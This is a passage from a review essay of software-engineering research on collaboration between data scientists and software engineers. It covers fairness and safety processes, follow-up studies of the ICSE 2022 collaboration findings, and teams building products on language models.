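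*Building Fair Products* (2024), a Carnegie Mellon University lecture by Kästner and Sherry Wu, proposes a fairness process in which teams would have to discuss possible discrimination in their requirements documents, report fairness along with accuracy, pass an audit before release and monitor the product afterward. It also recommends giving everyone basic training and leaving the difficult work to experts, which resembles the T-shaped approach to engineering.

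Kästner makes the same argument about safety. In *Planning for Mistakes* (2025), he and Bogdan Vasilescu tell students to treat a model as an unreliable component and make the product safe despite the model's errors. A smart toaster can have a thermal fuse that cuts the power whatever the model predicts. In a self-driving car, a simpler program can check the model's steering commands and replace a risky one with a safe default. To decide what protection is needed, a team lists everyone the product could affect, what each person could lose and what it must do to prevent that loss. For a driverless train, the list would include people living near the tracks as well as passengers.

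Both arguments imply more work for the product team. Improving the model is still useful, but someone with authority over the rest of the product has to decide what happens when the model is wrong.

### Whether better teamwork is enough

A company could follow all of this advice on teamwork and still not want a fair product. If the payment company loses more money to missed fraud than to annoyed customers, its managers may look at the table above and decide to change nothing, even if their teams communicated well.

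Kästner largely concedes the point. He writes in *Fairness* that product owners can usually put their own goals first, and that developers may struggle to persuade them to pursue fairness when it reduces profit. Colleagues may see people who push for fairness as troublemakers, and central responsible-AI teams rarely have much power over products. His remedies therefore include pressure from customers and regulators, and support from senior management, including a willingness to cancel a project. In *Responsible Engineering*, another chapter of the book, he adds that software licenses have long helped companies avoid liability for the harm their programs cause.

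Teamwork is still useful despite this objection. Some unfairness comes from ignorance, such as when a model works badly for a group that hardly appears in its training data. Collecting more data about that group can make the model fairer and more accurate, and a company may be glad to do it once someone points out the problem. Written requirements also make it harder for managers to say later that they did not know. A company that wants or has to make a fair product still needs people to define, test and monitor fairness.

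Outside demands can provide some of the missing motivation. In US employment cases, courts often ask whether one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of another's, and an employer that falls short may have to justify the difference. That gives a team something definite to test, much as a privacy rule does. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of recent research, describes a similar development for explainability. Studies in healthcare and finance suggest that employers are now more likely to explicitly assign people to design explanations, and practitioners in Germany attributed their formal requirements partly to regulation and clients. The review also found that practitioners worried documentation could become a compliance exercise instead of prompting them to think about the product.

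## What later research confirmed, added and questioned

As of June 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 122 works citing the ICSE 2022 study. The total includes any paper that cites the study, even one that mentions it only once to establish that collaboration is hard. Papers that gathered new evidence on the same problems matter more here.

### Agreement from recorded talks

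Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, used recorded talks instead of interviews. They presented the paper at ICSE in 2023 and posted it online in July 2026. They analyzed 73 videos (66 hours) from the MLOps community, an online group of more than 11,000 people who put models into production. Well over half of the speakers were managers, founders or other leaders. The researchers found 17 "anti-patterns", or recurring bad ways of working.

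Mailach and Siegmund compared their results with five earlier papers. They matched 11 of the 17 challenges that the original study describes under separate headings.

| Area of the original study | Challenges | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and planning | 4 | 4 |
| Training data | 5 | 4 |
| Responsibilities and culture | 4 | 3 |
| Quality assurance | 4 | 0 |

The agreement lends some support to the original findings because these speakers were talking to other practitioners, whereas the original participants had been told that the study was about collaboration challenges. The talks also include some of management's perspective, which the original study mostly lacked. Data scientists in that study complained that other teams would not give them data. Speakers in the videos explained that such requests fail because supplying data takes up the other team's time and brings it no benefit.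 One speaker recalled executives who saw the data scientists as "a money suck" because they kept asking for data and put nothing into production.

Still, this is weaker than a replication, which would have started with the 17 challenges and a rule for deciding when the evidence failed to support one. Mailach and Siegmund knew the earlier paper, matched their findings to it afterwards, and write that their study is "not confirmatory by design". Some matches are also partial. For example, the original study reported that model teams struggled both to understand data and to reach people who could explain it, but the matching evidence covers only missing documentation. The videos date from April 2020 to May 2022, so they can't show whether the problems lasted.

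The researchers' table of matches shows none for quality assurance, but this gap is hard to interpret. In the first round, they selected videos by searching the transcripts for the word "team", which could easily miss a talk about testing. They do list missing production metrics as a cause of failure, which is close to the original finding that model teams could not tell when a model was good enough. The table also omits siloing, but their text names it as a root cause of tension between teams.

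Mailach and Siegmund's additions were mostly about leadership. Six of their 17 anti-patterns come from what they call a "leadership vacuum", where nobody with enough knowledge of data science is making decisions. One company that needed data pipelines kept trying to hire data scientists, apparently because the job title had "data" in it. At another, a developer built a pipeline in the programming language Scala, although the rest of the team worked in Python and struggled to maintain it. Building ML products because of hype was the most common theme, appearing in 34 of the 73 videos. Difficulty getting a model into production came up in 27. Mailach and Siegmund warn against reading these counts as a measure of severity.

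These findings shift some of the blame away from the two professions. Even if a data scientist and an engineer agree on a perfect interface, the company may have been wrong to start the product at all. The speakers also recommended tools, such as a shared store for models and their records, but said that tools often ease problems without fixing their organizational causes. They said this even though about 15% of the companies in the sample were in the ML platform business and so had a reason to promote tools.

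### A company that makes hardware

Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, interviewed 12 practitioners, half of them data scientists, at a global semiconductor company that uses models for tasks such as finding defects in images. They identified 16 challenges, and unclear roles came up most often. Data scientists often did everything from extracting data to running the finished model, because most teams had no data engineers or ML engineers. Staff also tended to assume that another department handled data storage and infrastructure.

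The researchers call unclear roles the most critical challenge, but they counted mentions of each challenge and did not measure the harm it caused. Five of the 16 challenges were each mentioned by only one participant.

When the product is hardware, making one can take weeks or months, and the company makes relatively few, so there is less data to learn from. An early misunderstanding may surface only after it has affected an expensive, irreversible production step. Physicists and process engineers also add their own vocabularies to the project. One participant described an integration task that people had expected to take 100 hours but that took about two after the departments talked directly about what each needed.

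Trust was also difficult. One data scientist's model marked more defects than human inspectors did, and some colleagues concluded that the model was worse, although the data scientist thought it was reliable.

Azamnouri and colleagues argue that these conditions amplify familiar problems. That is plausible, but they had no software company for comparison. The semiconductor company's matrix organization, in which people from different departments join projects as needed, could explain much of the confusion over roles even if hardware did not contribute. The researchers describe strict data rules, including bans on cloud storage, as more specific to the semiconductor industry, but some model teams in the original study could not use the cloud either.

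### Which tasks need both professions

In *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, Busquim, Lima and colleagues (2024) used two focus groups to ask five data scientists and two software engineers which tasks the two professions should work on together. All seven agreed on integrating the model, and nobody disagreed about deploying it or arranging access to data. They saw much less need for collaboration when selecting data or evaluating the model. One engineer said, "I have no idea how our ML model was evaluated," and did not seem concerned.

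This conflicts less than it seems to with the original study's advice that teams plan testing together, because several participants wanted business owners involved in evaluation. One data scientist pointed out that a team might work hard to avoid false alarms when the business is worried about missed cases instead. The person who knows this may be a product manager, and a software engineer may have nothing to add.

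The groups also rated six recommendations, all based partly on the original study. For every task, almost all participants supported defining clear responsibilities. But four of the seven doubted that encouraging each profession to learn the other's work mattered for most tasks. This is only a mild challenge to the original study's support for "T-shaped" professionals, because it rests on seven people's opinions about relevance.

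In *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Wu (2024) continued the search for a development process that suits both professions. The V-model comes from systems engineering, where teams build complex systems such as aircraft. A team first breaks the system into smaller and smaller parts, writing requirements at each level. It then assembles the parts and tests each level against its requirements. In a diagram, these two phases form a V.

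Wu discussed the idea with 11 practitioners from nine companies and concluded that it suits several of their collaboration problems but requires extra effort. For example, it makes testing the whole system a definite step, so someone has to be responsible for it. But Wu had sent the participants a list of problems from earlier research in advance, so their recognition of those problems is not independent confirmation. Wu also rates the V-model as poor at handling changing requirements, which is a serious drawback when nobody knows at the start what the machine-learning model will be able to do.

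### From accounts to code

The original researchers continued the work in a 2023 summary, *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, which collected problems from 50 papers based on surveys and interviews with more than 4,758 practitioners. That number is the total covered by the papers, not the number who reported any particular problem. Everything in the summary depends on what practitioners told researchers.

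In *The Product Beyond the Model*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined actual products, using open-source software because anyone can read its code. Of the first 500 results for "machine learning" on GitHub, only one was a product for end users. The rest were projects such as libraries, demonstrations and research experiments. The researchers therefore searched for code that builds a user interface and uses machine learning, then checked the candidates by hand. They found 262 products and studied 30 in depth, including a plant-identification app, a video-conferencing program and two programs for making deepfakes.

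Few of the 30 products had automated training, monitoring or tests for their models. This supports the original findings on quality assurance, which had no match in Mailach and Siegmund's work. This evidence also does not depend on anyone's memory or candor.

The original study described friction between data scientists and software engineers, but many of the products in *The Product Beyond the Model* had little visible involvement from data scientists, and their developers had not clearly separated the ML code from the rest. The paper describes most of its sample as closer to start-up development than the products in earlier interview studies, so the results may not apply to large companies. Researchers also can't tell from the code why a test is missing, or whether someone ran one privately.

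### Are these ordinary software-team problems?

Poor documentation, unclear responsibilities and arguments about code quality also occur in ordinary software projects. Mailach and Siegmund leave open whether their anti-patterns are specific to ML. They note that software engineers already knew that adding people to a late project doesn't rescue it. They also see a parallel with Conway's law, the observation that a system's structure tends to copy the communication structure of the organization that built it.

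Job advertisements give this doubt some support. Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, compared 500 advertisements for ML jobs with 500 for software engineering jobs, from five continents. Two people and a language model labeled the skills each one required, including those only implied. Employers required collaboration in 88.6% of the ML advertisements and communication in 72.2%. Overall, demand for such skills did not differ significantly between the two professions.

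Software employers stressed team practices, while ML employers stressed presenting work to an audience. Fewer than half of the ML advertisements that asked for communication said whom the new employee would communicate with. Advertisements only record what employers ask for, and a company may not know what its teams lack. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ML work needs far more teamwork than other software work.

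Other problems seem to come from machine learning itself. Busquim and colleagues cite research by Wan and others that compared ML systems with other software. Practitioners in that research linked uncertainty about requirements and effort to the amount of experimenting with data that ML involves. An ML team may not know in advance whether what it has been asked to build is possible, whereas a programmer adding a payment page usually knows it can be done, even if they badly underestimate the work.

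Data creates another difference between models and ordinary programs. Both can mishandle unexpected data, but a developer can read a program's rules and see what they assume, whereas nobody wrote down the assumptions a model learned from its examples. One speaker in the MLOps videos described a colleague whose model worked in training and then went "haywire" in use. The colleague discovered by chance that the training data came from only one of several streams.

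Problems with jargon, documentation and unclear roles seem largely not specific to machine learning, and companies can borrow remedies for them from ordinary software engineering. Problems with effort estimates, training data and deciding when a model is good enough do seem specific to it. A firmer answer would require a study that asks ML teams and ordinary software teams in the same companies the same questions.

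### Products built on language models

The original study was mainly about organizations that trained their own models. A product that sends prompts, or written instructions, to another company's language model may have no model team of the kind the study described, and no training data for teams to disagree about.

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied products that use language models at Microsoft. They interviewed 26 people and then emailed a survey to 12,878. Of the 332 who responded, 182 answered the part about language models. The response rate was under 3%, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. The survey also asked about components without language models. Comparing the two sets of answers might have helped with the first doubt, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

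The problem of vague requirements persisted and probably got worse. When a model writes a concluding slide for a presentation, for example, many different slides would be acceptable, and there is no list of correct answers. One participant said the hardest question was "What is a bug?" and that the team had argued about it many times. In the survey, 57% of respondents had developed their own measures of quality through repeated discussion, sometimes with experts such as linguists.

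Data scientists remained useful even though they were not training the model. Software engineers are used to tests that must all pass, so one participant had to explain to them that 63 failures on a benchmark could be acceptable, because the benchmark was meant to reveal the system's limits. About a third of respondents had involved data scientists in writing tests, and nearly all of those respondents found it helpful. A participant on a team without a data scientist said that when something went wrong, "we don't know how to remedy this".

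Testing of the whole product also remained weak, since the new difficulties drew attention to prompts and models. Only 38% of respondents had set up automated end-to-end tests. Unrealistic expectations also persisted. A participant at the semiconductor company told Azamnouri and colleagues that people expected language models to save a lot of time and overlooked the work of integrating, adapting and running them.

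Where the 2022 study found friction over training data, later research found friction over test data and users' data. At Microsoft, 42% of respondents reported relying on invented test cases, often written by a language model, because they had little access to real ones. Privacy rules also stopped developers from reading customers' conversations with the product. Some teams had a second language model read the conversations and report only on their quality. Half of the respondents used language models as graders in some form, but about two-thirds said such grading was unreliable.

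The handoff also changes when the model comes from an outside supplier. Nobody has to rewrite a data scientist's notebook, but the product team has to test everything again if the supplier releases a new version of the model. About 40% of respondents reported trouble with such changes. A product team probably has even less negotiating power over an outside supplier than over a data science department in its own company, although the Microsoft study did not examine this.

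The biggest contrast is in responsibility for fairness and safety. Only two of the 45 original interviewees had received a fairness requirement. At Microsoft, a Deployment Safety Board had to approve every feature based on a language model before release, and again after a major change such as a new model. Even so, only 40% of respondents reported evaluating bias and fairness, while 56% reported evaluating safety and 60% security. Some of the others may have left that evaluation to specialists.

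This improvement should not be credited to language models. Microsoft is a very large company with its own review boards and testing tools, and the original study had already found that monitoring was most established in big tech. A start-up can use the same language model without review boards, testing tools or established monitoring.

These results also come from 2024, before many developers turned to agents, systems in which a language model carries out a series of actions, such as editing and running code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that existing interview studies of AI-based software predate that shift, and its researchers knew of no earlier interview study of people building agents for software engineering. There is little evidence yet about which of the original problems remain for teams whose product acts on its own.
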